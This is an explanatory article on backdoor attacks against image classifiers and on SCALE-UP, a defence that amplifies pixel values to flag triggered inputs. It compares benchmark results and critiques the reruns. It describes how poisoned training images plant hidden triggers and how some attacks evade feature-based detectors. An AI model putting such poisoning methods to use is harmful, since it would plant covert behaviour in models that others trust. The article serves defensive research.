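# Detecting backdoored images by amplifying pixels and watching a classifier's confidence, and how attackers evade the test

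## Backdoored image classifiers and the task of screening inputs

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor is a second behaviour hidden in the network by an attacker. The network still classifies ordinary pictures normally, but it gives a picture containing a certain pattern, the trigger, a label the attacker chose in advance, the target class. Researchers have worked on the problem since 2017, and *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared code base for comparing methods, implements 20 attacks and 32 defences. Some defences leave the network unchanged and check each incoming picture for signs of a trigger. Some of these checks multiply the picture's pixel values, or the network's own parameters, and treat the picture as suspicious if the prediction hardly changes.

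Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration in *BadNets*. They trained a road-sign detector that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs more than 90% of the time when the signs had a small sticker on them. Its average accuracy on clean signs stayed close to that of a network without the backdoor. They then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, where confidence is the probability a network assigns to a label.

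The paper assumes a victim who pays someone else to train a network, or downloads one, and accepts it if it does well on pictures held back for testing. Those pictures contain no triggers, so the test cannot reveal the backdoor. In the paper's experiments with handwritten digits, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to assign the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

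### How poisoned images plant a backdoor

The usual method is to tamper with the training pictures. The attacker takes some benign samples, adds the trigger, changes their labels to the target class and puts these poisoned samples into the training set. Training then runs as it always does: it adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, to make a loss $\mathcal{L}$ small, where the loss measures how far the network's output is from the label. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, write the resulting objective as

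$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N_b}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{N_p}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x'_j;\theta),\,y_t\big).$$

The first sum runs over the $N_b$ benign images $x_i$ and is small when the network $f$ gives each one its true label $y_i$. The second runs over the $N_p$ poisoned images $x'_j$ and is small when $f$ gives all of them the target class $y_t$. The two objectives barely conflict, because benign images do not contain the trigger and a modern network has ample capacity to learn both.

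The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger, $N_p/(N_b+N_p)$. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a rate of 10% to study how backdoored networks behave. At that rate, a training set of 50,000 images contains 5,000 poisoned ones. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the trained network assigns to the target class.

For many triggers the poisoned image itself has a simple form:

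$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t.$$

Here $t$ is the trigger pattern, $m$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1 that sets how opaque the pattern is at each pixel, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

Gu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside their sign detector. In its last convolutional layer they found three groups of neurons that activated only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the input weights of those neurons by ten, then retrained the network's final layers to recognise Swedish signs. Compared with retraining without the scaling, this lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 49.7% on triggered signs and from 74.9% to 71.3% on clean ones. Scaling up a few parameters therefore strengthened the backdoor much more than it hurt normal behaviour, at least when the experimenters already knew which neurons to scale.

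### The attacks that recur

BadNets, in the form most later papers use, sets the mask to 1 inside a small patch and 0 elsewhere. Hou and colleagues give the standard example, a white 3×3-pixel square in the bottom right corner. Blend, from Chen, Liu and colleagues' *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), sets the mask to a low constant value over the whole picture, so that a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise shows faintly through. The attack succeeds more often when the overlay is more opaque, so the attacker can keep it faint in the training pictures, where someone might notice it, and make it stronger during the attack.

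WaNet bends the picture slightly with a smooth warping field instead of overlaying anything on it. Nguyen and Tran, who introduced it in *WaNet* (2021), found that networks are excellent at detecting such distortions, which people tend to miss. Their networks at first learned pixel-level traces of the warp instead of the warp itself. They fixed this by adding randomly warped pictures with correct labels during training, which requires control of the training process as well as the data.

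ISSBA borrows from steganography, the hiding of messages in images, and uses a neural network to hide a different, invisible pattern in every picture. This defeats defences that look for one pattern common to all poisoned samples. BATT uses rotation as its trigger, so the classifier assigns a picture turned by the chosen angle to the target class. Hou and colleagues class BATT as a physical attack, since someone can turn a real object in front of a camera.

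A person who checks the labels of a poisoned training set could catch any of these, because a picture of a dog labelled "aeroplane" looks wrong. Label-consistent attacks avoid this by poisoning only pictures that already belong to the target class. The network would learn little from a trigger on an easily recognised picture, so the attacker first makes the content harder to recognise, which leaves the trigger as the easier clue. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of doing this: small adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes computed to confuse a network, and synthesis with a generative model.

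Many backdoor detectors examine a network's internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, and look for a cluster of poisoned samples separate from the benign ones. The Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks make the two groups harder to tell apart. They keep the correct labels on some training images that contain the trigger, and they use a weaker or less complete trigger in training than at attack time, so the network cannot rely on the trigger alone. "Adaptive" in their names refers to evading these feature-cluster detectors, whereas an adaptive attack on an amplification test would be designed with knowledge of that test.

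*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defence, describes the Adaptive-Blend attack as stealthy in the features but not in the image, and WaNet as the reverse. A detector's success against one is therefore little evidence that it can catch the other.

### How likely such an attack is

Nobody has yet reported a hidden trigger doing harm outside a laboratory. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run for the US intelligence agencies, states that such triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". The programme's teams ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Other researchers have found uploaded models that run malicious code, but this is a more ordinary kind of sabotage than a hidden trigger.

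The report still treats the threat as serious because much of what goes into a modern model comes from strangers. For instance, the images in a large collection are often hosted across many web domains. When a domain's registration lapses, an attacker can buy it and serve altered images to anyone who later downloads the collection.

The number of images an attacker must alter is less clear than the literature suggests. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, estimate that attacks usually require altering 5% to 10% of the training set, while a real attacker controls under 0.1% of open data. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, measured the smallest share of the training set that must be altered for each attack to succeed 90% of the time. They report 7% for BadNets and Blend and 10% for WaNet, but 0.4% for a label-consistent attack and 0.3% for Adaptive-Patch.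 Their own attack needs 0.01% or less.

The figure for Blend is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which Chen and colleagues added 115 poisoned pictures to about 600,000, or 0.02%, and reached a success rate above 80%. Their model had to recognise the faces of 1,283 people, a very different task from the small benchmarks common today. The required poisoning rate evidently depends on the data and the strength of the trigger as well as the type of attack. The rate matters only to an attacker who secretly adds pictures to someone else's training set. An attacker who trains the network and then sells it or gives it away can poison as many pictures as they like, and this is the main concern for the buyer of a finished model.

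### Screening compared with the other defences

A defender can remove poisoned samples from the training set, or change the training process so that the network does not learn from them. Once the network is trained, the defender can inspect it for a backdoor and try to remove one, for example by pruning neurons or training further. Input screening, which Hou and colleagues compare to a firewall, takes place while the network is in use. The defender checks each incoming image for a trigger and withholds the prediction if one is found.

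One reason to screen inputs is that the other defences usually involve training something, which many users of ready-made models lack the resources to do. Screening is also a fallback, because Reese and colleagues call completely removing a backdoor without damaging the network an unsolved problem. In one of their programme's contests, a method that rejected suspicious inputs scored 0.79 on a measure that combines blocked attacks with preserved normal behaviour, while simple pruning scored 0.52. A variant that corrected the network's internal activations, so that even a triggered picture got its right label, did better than both. But the rejection method had first learned from 288 example networks, half of them backdoored, which is far more help than an ordinary user has.

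Screening inputs delays every prediction and rejects some benign images. It also leaves the backdoor in the network, so any poisoned sample it misses has the effect the attacker intended.

### What the defender can see

Screening methods differ in how much access to the network they need. The most restricted defender can only send images to a rented model over the internet and get back one label for each. SCALE-UP, by Guo and colleagues, was the first pixel amplification test and is designed for this defender. It assumes no knowledge of the model or the attack, and has one version for defenders with no benign images and another for those with a few from each class.

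A second defender also receives the probabilities behind the label. STRIP, an older screen, needs these because it lays other pictures over the input and measures how much the prediction varies. The third has the whole network on their own machine and can read and change its parameters. Hou and colleagues design for a user in this third position, who has downloaded a suspicious model and has a small set of benign images but lacks the computing power to repair the model. Researchers call the first setting "black-box" and the last "white-box", and use "grey-box" loosely for anything in between.

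If a detector that reads the whole network beats one that reads only labels on a benchmark, part of the gain may come from the extra access. None of the three defenders has a known example of the trigger, so they must set a threshold for flagging inputs without having seen a poisoned sample.

### Measuring a detector

A screen usually reduces each image to a score and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, four poisoned images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and five benign images score 0.75, 0.65, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The screen flags three of the four poisoned images, so the true positive rate is 75%. It also flags two of the five benign images, so the false positive rate is 40%.

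AUROC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the poisoned sample scores higher in 16, so the AUROC is 0.80. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but not that the defender knows its value.

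F1 combines the true positive rate with precision, the share of flagged pictures that really are poisoned. Precision here is three out of five, or 0.6, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times 0.6\times 0.75}{0.6+0.75}\approx 0.67.$$

Unlike the other measures, F1 depends on how common poisoned samples are. If the same four poisoned images were mixed with 5,000 benign ones and the true and false positive rates stayed the same, the screen would raise 2,000 false alarms for three correct ones. F1 would drop to about 0.003, but the AUROC would not change. Many experiments test on roughly equal numbers of poisoned and benign images, so their F1 scores are of very little use to a service that receives one attack in a million images.

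Some papers instead report a detector's effect on the whole system. *BaDExpert* (2023), which introduces another input detector, counts each poisoned image caught as a failed attack and each benign image rejected as a wrong answer. Detectors can then be compared with methods that repair the model, using clean accuracy, which should stay high, and attack success rate, which should fall.

### The standard test images

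Most of the evidence comes from four image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and lorries. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has more than 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects at 64×64 pixels, with 500 training pictures for each. It is a smaller version of ImageNet-1K, which has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers often use a subset of ImageNet-1K's classes, commonly 200, to keep the larger pictures while reducing computation.

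Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of defence papers test on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a still simpler set of handwritten digits, and that only about 20% use ImageNet-1K. Computing time explains much of this. When they ran 15 defences in over 3,000 experiments, many runs on ImageNet-1K hit the time limit of ten hours or more. Several of the defences that finished either blocked the attack but ruined the network's accuracy on clean pictures, or kept the accuracy but let the attack through. Results on CIFAR-10 are therefore weak evidence of how well a defence works on large photographs. The review also found that about 58% of the papers consider an attacker who knows the defence, so the results in the rest, even on small pictures, assume an attacker who does not adapt to it.

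## How the pixel amplification test works

SCALE-UP, the test for a defender who sees only labels, grew out of an experiment on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues tested networks with a BadNets backdoor, with an ISSBA backdoor, and with no backdoor. They multiplied the pixel values of test images by larger and larger numbers and recorded each network's confidence in the label it had given the original image. As the multiplier grew, average confidence in the backdoored networks fell for benign images but stayed fairly level for poisoned ones. In the clean network, it fell for both. The researchers named this difference scaled prediction consistency and supported it with a theorem about a simplified kind of network.

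The clean network serves as a control. Its falling curves suggest that a trigger doesn't keep confidence from falling under amplification unless the network has learned to react to it. But the control doesn't show why the backdoored network's curve stays level, because the two networks' curves track different labels. For an image of a frog with a trigger, the clean network's curve shows confidence in "frog", while the backdoored network's curve shows confidence in the target class. That curve may stay level because the trigger still works after amplification, or because the backdoored network puts very bright images in the target class whether or not they contain a trigger. The average curves fit both explanations.

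Guo and colleagues poisoned enough training images for both backdoors in the experiment to reach an attack success rate of at least 99%. They acknowledge that detection may get much worse when an attack succeeds less often. They later repeated the measurement on Tiny ImageNet, using VGG-19 instead of the ResNet-34 from the first experiment. They report that confidence fell much faster for benign images than for poisoned ones, which is a weaker finding than confidence staying level for poisoned images.

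An average can also hide large differences between images. An average confidence of 0.9 for poisoned images could mean that every image scores 0.9, or that nine in ten score 1.0 and the tenth scores 0. A screen could catch every poisoned image in the first case but would miss a tenth of them in the second.

### From brighter triggers to brighter images

The idea came from research on how easily a backdoor attack fails. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) planted a BadNets backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers, using a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels, and then altered the square at test time. Moving it by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels from their original value of 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them made almost no difference. The same experiment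 had appeared a year earlier in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020).

Li and colleagues tried to break the attack by changing the trigger. They reasoned that a user who does not know the trigger cannot alter it precisely, but can still change it by flipping or shrinking the whole image. In one network, shrinking the image by four pixels and padding the edges cut the success rate of the BadNets attack from 100% to 1.6%, but also reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 87.6%. Guo and colleagues instead looked for a change that the attack survives. Their method, SCALE-UP, brightens every pixel, because the defender does not know which ones belong to the trigger, and checks whether the prediction changes.

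The experiment with the grey square gives only modest support for this step. It used one patch trigger on one dataset, and it brightened the trigger but left the rest of the image unchanged. Guo and colleagues cite it as evidence that a brighter trigger may improve the attack, but the success rate was already 100% at the original grey value, so brightening the trigger could not have raised it.

For triggers laid over the image, arithmetic fills part of the gap. If $x'$ is an image $x$ with the trigger pattern $t$ applied through the mask $m$, multiplying it by $n$ gives

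$$n\cdot x'=(1-m)\odot(n\cdot x)+m\odot(n\cdot t).$$

Before any clipping, multiplying the pixels of a backdoored image by $n$ makes both the image and its trigger $n$ times as bright, wherever the trigger is. This also amplifies the invisible pattern that ISSBA hides in an image, so a pixel change of 0.01 becomes 0.11 at a multiplier of 11.

Brightening an image does not strengthen WaNet's warp or BATT's rotation, because brightening it before or after the warp or rotation gives the same result. If the test catches these attacks, it cannot be because brightening made the trigger stronger.

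### The steps of SCALE-UP

The version without benign images, which Guo and colleagues call data-free, needs a set $S$ of multipliers, for which they suggest 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and a threshold $T$. To check an image $x$, the defender does the following:

1. Send $x$ to the classifier $C$ and note the label, $C(x)$.
2. Make five copies of $x$ and multiply every pixel value by 3 in one copy, by 5 in the next, and so on up to 11.
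3. Clip each copy by replacing every value above the permitted maximum with the maximum.
4. Send the copies to the classifier and note their labels.
5. Compute the share of copies whose label matches $C(x)$.
6. Flag the image if this share exceeds $T$.

The share computed in step 5 is the scaled prediction consistency, or SPC:

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n\in S}\mathbb{I}\{C(\mathrm{clip}(n\cdot x))=C(x)\}.$$

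Here $|S|$ is the number of multipliers, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The score excludes the original image, since it would always match itself. An image therefore scores 0 if every amplified copy gets a new label.

### What amplification does to the pixels

Clipping is necessary because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, or from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file. The table shows the values of a very dark, a fairly dark and a white pixel under each of the five multipliers.

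| Original value | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pixel of value $p$ reaches the maximum when $n\cdot p\ge 1$, or $p\ge 1/n$. At a multiplier of 3, every value of at least 0.33 becomes white, and at 11, every value of at least 0.091 becomes white. On the scale from 0 to 255, a multiplier of 11 makes all 232 values from 24 upwards identical, so only the 24 darkest values remain distinct.

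Besides brightening the image, amplification therefore erases detail in the bright parts and exaggerates it in the dark parts. At a multiplier of 5, pixel values of 0.2 and 1.0 both become 1.0, while the gap between 0.05 and 0.2 grows from 0.15 to 0.75. At a multiplier of 11, that gap shrinks to 0.45, because the lighter pixel is already at its maximum while the darker one keeps rising.

Colours shift as well, because a pixel's red, green and blue values can reach the maximum of 1 at different multipliers. A dark reddish-brown pixel (0.3, 0.1 and 0.05) becomes orange at a multiplier of 5 (1, 0.5 and 0.25) and pale yellow at 11 (1, 1 and 0.55). The network's predicted label for a benign image can easily change, since the network has to recognise a ship or a frog with the wrong colours and much of its surface blank.

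Pure black and pure white pixels do not change when amplified, so a trigger made only of them stays the same at every multiplier. It may still stop working if the surrounding pixels turn white and it no longer stands out.

The BadNets trigger in the first experiment by Guo and colleagues was more complex, a 4×4 square of random pixel values. With three colour values per pixel, it contains 48 values. If these were spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplying them by 3 would leave about 16 below the maximum. Multiplying them by 11 would leave only about four, making the square almost entirely white. A network that still assigns the target class at that point is responding to patterns other than the exact one it saw in training.

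### Two images scored by hand

Suppose a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier has "lorry" as its target class. The defender checks a benign picture of a ship and a picture of a frog with the trigger added. The labels in the table are invented for illustration.

| Image | Original | ×3 | ×5 | ×7 | ×9 | ×11 | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign ship | ship | ship | ship | aeroplane | aeroplane | aeroplane | 2/5 = 0.4 |
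| Poisoned frog | lorry | lorry | lorry | lorry | lorry | aeroplane | 4/5 = 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the defender accepts the ship and flags the frog. The test depends only on whether the label changes, so the defender does not need to know that the second picture shows a frog or that "lorry" is the target class.

With five multipliers, the SPC can take only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A threshold of 0.41 therefore flags the same images as one of 0.59. The strictest useful rule is to flag only images that score 1, meaning their label never changes. If 8% of benign images score 1, any threshold that flags images will have a false positive rate of at least 8%.

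Using more multipliers gives the score a finer scale. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines the same score with the eleven multipliers from 2 to 12, which allows twelve values. Different papers may therefore use the same name for slightly different tests. On Tiny ImageNet, Guo and colleagues found that detection improved as $n$ increased, and in most cases was best at 11 or more. They describe $n$ there as the number of coefficients but use the same letter elsewhere for the multiplier, so it is unclear whether a defender needs 11 copies or a largest multiplier of 11.

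They also recommend no threshold, leaving the choice to the defender. Pal and colleagues argue that a realistic method should not require users to set a threshold by hand. The problem is worst for the data-free version, because a defender without any benign images cannot measure how many a given threshold would reject.

A reviewer of the SCALE-UP paper objected that losing about 2% of video frames to false alarms would be unacceptable in a self-driving car. At 30 frames a second, that would be 36 frames a minute. *Rebuttal*, the published reply to the reviewers, says that every detector trades false alarms against missed attacks, and that users can adjust the threshold. Because the test has only six possible scores, they can adjust it only in large steps.

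### Why the test counts labels

Guo and colleagues measured confidence in the original experiment, which they could do because they ran the networks themselves. They say the average confidence across the amplified copies could serve as the test score. But their defender receives only labels, so their test counts labels instead. Hou and colleagues assume the defender has the whole model, and their test uses confidence.

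Counting matching labels is a cruder measure than tracking confidence. The label is the class with the highest probability, which with ten classes can be little more than 10%. If the confidence in "ship" falls from 0.99 to 0.40 and every other class stays below 0.40, the label is still "ship" and the copy counts as a match, even though the network has become far less certain. If "ship" instead slips from 0.51 to 0.49 while "aeroplane" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the copy no longer matches, even though the confidences have barely changed. An image can therefore keep a perfect SPC after the network has lost most of its confidence in the label, so a gap between the average confidence curves does not guarantee an equally clear gap between the SPC scores.

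### Correcting for classes that are naturally stable

Guo and colleagues computed SPC scores for benign images in backdoored networks and found that images from some classes kept their labels much more often than images from others. Benign images from these stable classes cause false alarms. The second version of SCALE-UP, called data-limited, corrects for this using a few benign images from each class. Guo and colleagues assume 100 per class in their experiments, and in tests on Tiny ImageNet, detection improved with the number of images up to about 100 per class.

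The defender first computes the SPC of every benign image in class $i$, then the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of those scores. When the classifier labels a new image $\hat y$, the defender adjusts the image's SPC using $\mu_{\hat y}$ and $\sigma_{\hat y}$.

The usual way to make such an adjustment is a standard score, which subtracts the mean and divides the result by the standard deviation:

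$$z(x)=\frac{\mathrm{SPC}(x)-\mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}.$$

The formula printed in the paper is different. It divides only the mean by the standard deviation and subtracts the result from the SPC:

$$\mathrm{NSPC}(x)=\mathrm{SPC}(x)-\frac{\mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}.$$

The difference can reverse the ranking of two images. In the following example, one image is labeled "frog" and the other "ship", and both have an SPC of 0.8.

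| Predicted label | Class mean | Standard deviation | SPC | Standard score | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.67 | −1.2 |
| Ship | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.0 | −2.2 |

Benign frogs often score around 0.8, so a frog with that score is not unusual, but benign ships cluster tightly around 0.3, so a ship that scores 0.8 is very unusual. The standard score correctly ranks the ship as far more suspicious, but the printed formula ranks the frog higher. Both formulas give the same order among images with the same predicted label. They disagree only when a defender compares images across classes, which is the comparison the correction is meant for.

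The printed formula may be a misprint. The paper's expression for the standard deviation contains another apparent slip, since it subtracts the mean score from the image $x$ instead of from $\mathrm{SPC}(x)$. But Guo and colleagues also write that they "automatically balance two terms" of the formula to bring them to the same level. This makes sense if the formula really has two separate terms, because $\mu/\sigma$ can easily be 2 or 3 while the SPC never exceeds 1. They do not explain how the balancing works. The README of their released code describes how to extract SPC scores and reproduce the WaNet results, but not the class correction. Two people who reimplement the data-limited version from the paper alone could end up with different detectors.

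The standard score works less well when benign images of the target class are naturally stable. When an attack succeeds, the classifier assigns the poisoned image to the target class, so the defender adjusts the image's score with that class's mean and standard deviation. If the class has a high mean, this adjustment lowers the poisoned image's score too. With a target-class mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a poisoned image with a perfect SPC of 1 gets a standard score of only 1. A benign image with an SPC of 0.6, from a class with a mean of 0.2 and the same standard deviation, gets a standard score of 2 and looks more suspicious.

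This worry is realistic because Hou and colleagues found that SCALE-UP wrongly flagged benign images of the target class much more often than benign images of other classes, in all eight attacks where they measured this. Their result also fits the possibility that a backdoored network tends to put very bright images in the target class, with or without a trigger.

Another mismatch arises when the classifier makes many mistakes, because the defender groups the benign images by their true class but adjusts new images by their predicted label. On CIFAR-10, where the backdoored networks were at least 90% accurate, the two usually agree. On Tiny ImageNet, the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had accuracies as low as 37%. A network that inaccurate mislabels most of the images used to compute the mean for "frog".

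The benefit of the correction was small in any case: in their main experiments, it raised the average AUROC by no more than 0.005.

### Running cost

With five multipliers, the defender needs six predictions for each image, one for the original and five for the copies. If a service charges per query, screening makes each prediction six times as expensive. Setting up the data-limited version takes another 6,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 120,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, with 100 benign images per class and six predictions for each image. The defender has to repeat the set-up only if the provider changes the model.

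Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 5% on CIFAR-10 compared with prediction without any defence, much less than these numbers suggest. They ran the test on a single graphics card, an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, and averaged the time over 1,000 runs. A reviewer asked how this was possible when the network has to process the image many times and can reuse none of the computation. *Rebuttal* explains that the network received all the copies in one batch, which graphics cards handle very efficiently. The same process also produces the ordinary prediction, so classification does not have to wait for the screening to finish.

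The 5% figure therefore measures waiting time, but the computation still grows about sixfold. A single 32×32 picture uses only a small part of a graphics card, which leaves room for the copies. A busy server that already fills its batches with other users' images lacks this spare capacity, so processing an image there would take closer to six times as long with the test. If a service accepts only one image at a time, *Rebuttal* proposes processing the copies in parallel, which keeps the delay short but takes more memory. Whoever runs the model can do this. A customer who rents the model can send several requests at once, if the provider allows it, but still pays for all six.

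## Benchmark results and what happened when others reran them

Guo and colleagues tested SCALE-UP against six attacks: BadNets, WaNet, ISSBA, a label-consistent attack, PhysicalBA and TUAP. PhysicalBA trains the network on transformed copies of patched images, so that the patch still works after it moves or changes in appearance. TUAP poisons only images of the target class, and its trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, computed to push classifiers towards that class. The researchers poisoned 5% to 10% of the training images, and every attack succeeded on more than 97% of triggered test images. The table gives the AUROC of the data-free version of SCALE-UP on two datasets and two types of network.

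| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.904 | 0.846 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.939 | 0.907 |
| TUAP | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.858 |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.943 | 0.893 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.948 | 0.767 |
| Average | 0.928 | 0.905 | 0.868 |

On ResNet-34, only TUAP scores below 0.9. On VGG-19, the average is lower, and ISSBA drops from 0.948 to 0.767, while TUAP becomes easier to detect. Changing the type of network can therefore move a score by 0.18, even when the researchers, test and dataset stay the same. The correction for naturally stable classes also helps more on VGG-19, where it raises the ISSBA score to 0.836 and the average to 0.887.

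The four other detectors in the comparison averaged between 0.742 and 0.802 on CIFAR-10. Most of SCALE-UP's lead comes from two attacks, WaNet and ISSBA. All four of the other detectors were close to chance on WaNet, and three were also close to chance on ISSBA. On the remaining four attacks, SCALE-UP averaged 0.926 and the next best detector, DeepSweep, averaged 0.894. DeepSweep normally fine-tunes the network as well, but Guo and colleagues left this step out because they assume the defender cannot change the model. The case for SCALE-UP as a general detector therefore depends heavily on WaNet and ISSBA, and later researchers failed to reproduce the WaNet result on CIFAR-10.

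Guo and colleagues also tested larger patches on Tiny ImageNet, and the AUROC stayed above 0.93. When they gave a CIFAR-10 network a backdoor for each of its ten classes, the AUROC was still at least 0.883.

A difference in training complicates the comparison between the two versions of the test. On CIFAR-10, networks with a WaNet or ISSBA backdoor can react strongly to any noisy or unusual picture, which Guo and colleagues consider a weakness of the attack because it makes the backdoor easier to notice. For the data-limited version and some additional experiments, they also poisoned a smaller number of images towards other labels, so that the networks would treat noisy pictures much as clean networks do.

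This could matter a great deal because amplified images look unusual. If a network assigns every odd-looking image to the target class, amplification changes the predicted labels of benign images from other classes, which makes them easy to tell from poisoned ones. Removing that behavior should make detection harder. But the two versions score almost the same on CIFAR-10, with 0.918 and 0.925 for WaNet and 0.945 for both on ISSBA. Either the extra poisoning had little effect, or the researchers used the same networks for both rows of their table.

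### Two reruns

Hou and colleagues and Pal and colleagues each reran SCALE-UP as a baseline for their own detector, so neither group had much reason to look for SCALE-UP's best settings. Hou and colleagues' rerun is also not fully independent, because Yiming Li co-wrote both that paper and the original. Hou and colleagues used the data-limited version, while Pal and colleagues used the plain score without class correction. The table compares the AUROCs on CIFAR-10.

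| Attack | Guo and colleagues, data-free | Guo and colleagues, data-limited | Hou and colleagues | Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.832 |
| Label-consistent | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.943 | 0.925 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.969 | – |
| TUAP | 0.816 | 0.830 | – | 0.813 |
| ISSBA | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.942 | – |
| WaNet | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.672 | 0.726 |
| Blend | – | – | 0.644 | 0.503 |

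The original results are more reproducible than the WaNet row suggests. For each of the other five attacks tested originally, at least one rerun scored within about 0.01 of the original. The lower BadNets score from Pal and colleagues is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 0.057, so much of that gap may come from chance differences between networks. The other two papers give no standard deviation for their scores.

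Chance is a poor explanation for the difference in WaNet scores. The three runs by Pal and colleagues had a standard deviation of 0.021, and the gap to the original score is about nine times that.

### What could explain the WaNet gap

The three groups used different set-ups on CIFAR-10:

| | Guo and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 |
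| Random changes to training images | None, except for PhysicalBA | Flips and crops | None |
| Poisoning rate | 5–10% | 10% | 10% |
| Extra random warps in WaNet training | Not stated | Yes | No |
| Multipliers | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | Toolbox default | 2 to 12 |
| Images scored | Test images and noisy copies | Test images | Training images |
| Target class | Chosen at random | Aeroplane | Car |

The extra warps, which WaNet's inventors added to keep networks from relying on pixel-level traces, are the most obvious possible explanation. Hou and colleagues think the warps explain a similar discrepancy for MSPC, the detector that Pal and colleagues propose. MSPC scored 0.747 on WaNet when Hou and colleagues reran it, compared with 0.933 in the original paper, and they point out that only their own networks were trained with the extra warps. But the warps cannot fully explain SCALE-UP's results, because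 Pal and colleagues left them out and still measured only 0.726.

The flips and crops are an unlikely cause for the same reason. Pal and colleagues trained without them, as Guo and colleagues did, and still got a low score. The poisoning rate is also an unlikely cause. When Hou and colleagues varied it between 2% and 10%, the WaNet score stayed between 0.67 and 0.77 and was lowest at 10%.

Guo and colleagues scored each test image with and without random noise of magnitude 0.05. This noise is hard to see in the original image, but multiplying the pixel values by 11 increases it to 0.55 in the dark parts. If the amplified noise makes the classifier change its predictions for benign images more readily, it raises the AUROC.

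Simple arithmetic limits how much of the gap this can account for. With equal numbers of noisy and noise-free images, the AUROC is the average of four comparisons, because poisoned images with and without noise each meet benign images with and without noise. Suppose the comparison with no noise on either side gave 0.672, the score Hou and colleagues found. To bring the average up to 0.918, the other three comparisons would have to be perfect:

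$$\frac{0.672+1+1+1}{4}=0.918.$$

Even that would be below 0.925, the original score for the data-limited version, the one Hou and colleagues reran. The noisy copies may have helped, but something else must also have differed.

Pal and colleagues scored training images, and the effect of that choice is harder to predict. A network has already learned the labels of its poisoned and benign training images, so its predictions for both may be more stable than for new images. The choice of multipliers seems less important, since more or larger ones generally helped on Tiny ImageNet.

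Network depth could explain the different results, because both reruns used ResNet-18 and the original used ResNet-34. But depth would have to matter mainly for WaNet, since the scores for ISSBA, PhysicalBA and the label-consistent attack barely changed. None of the three papers compares the two networks under otherwise identical conditions. The choice of target class could also matter, because some classes are naturally more stable, but the papers don't test that either.

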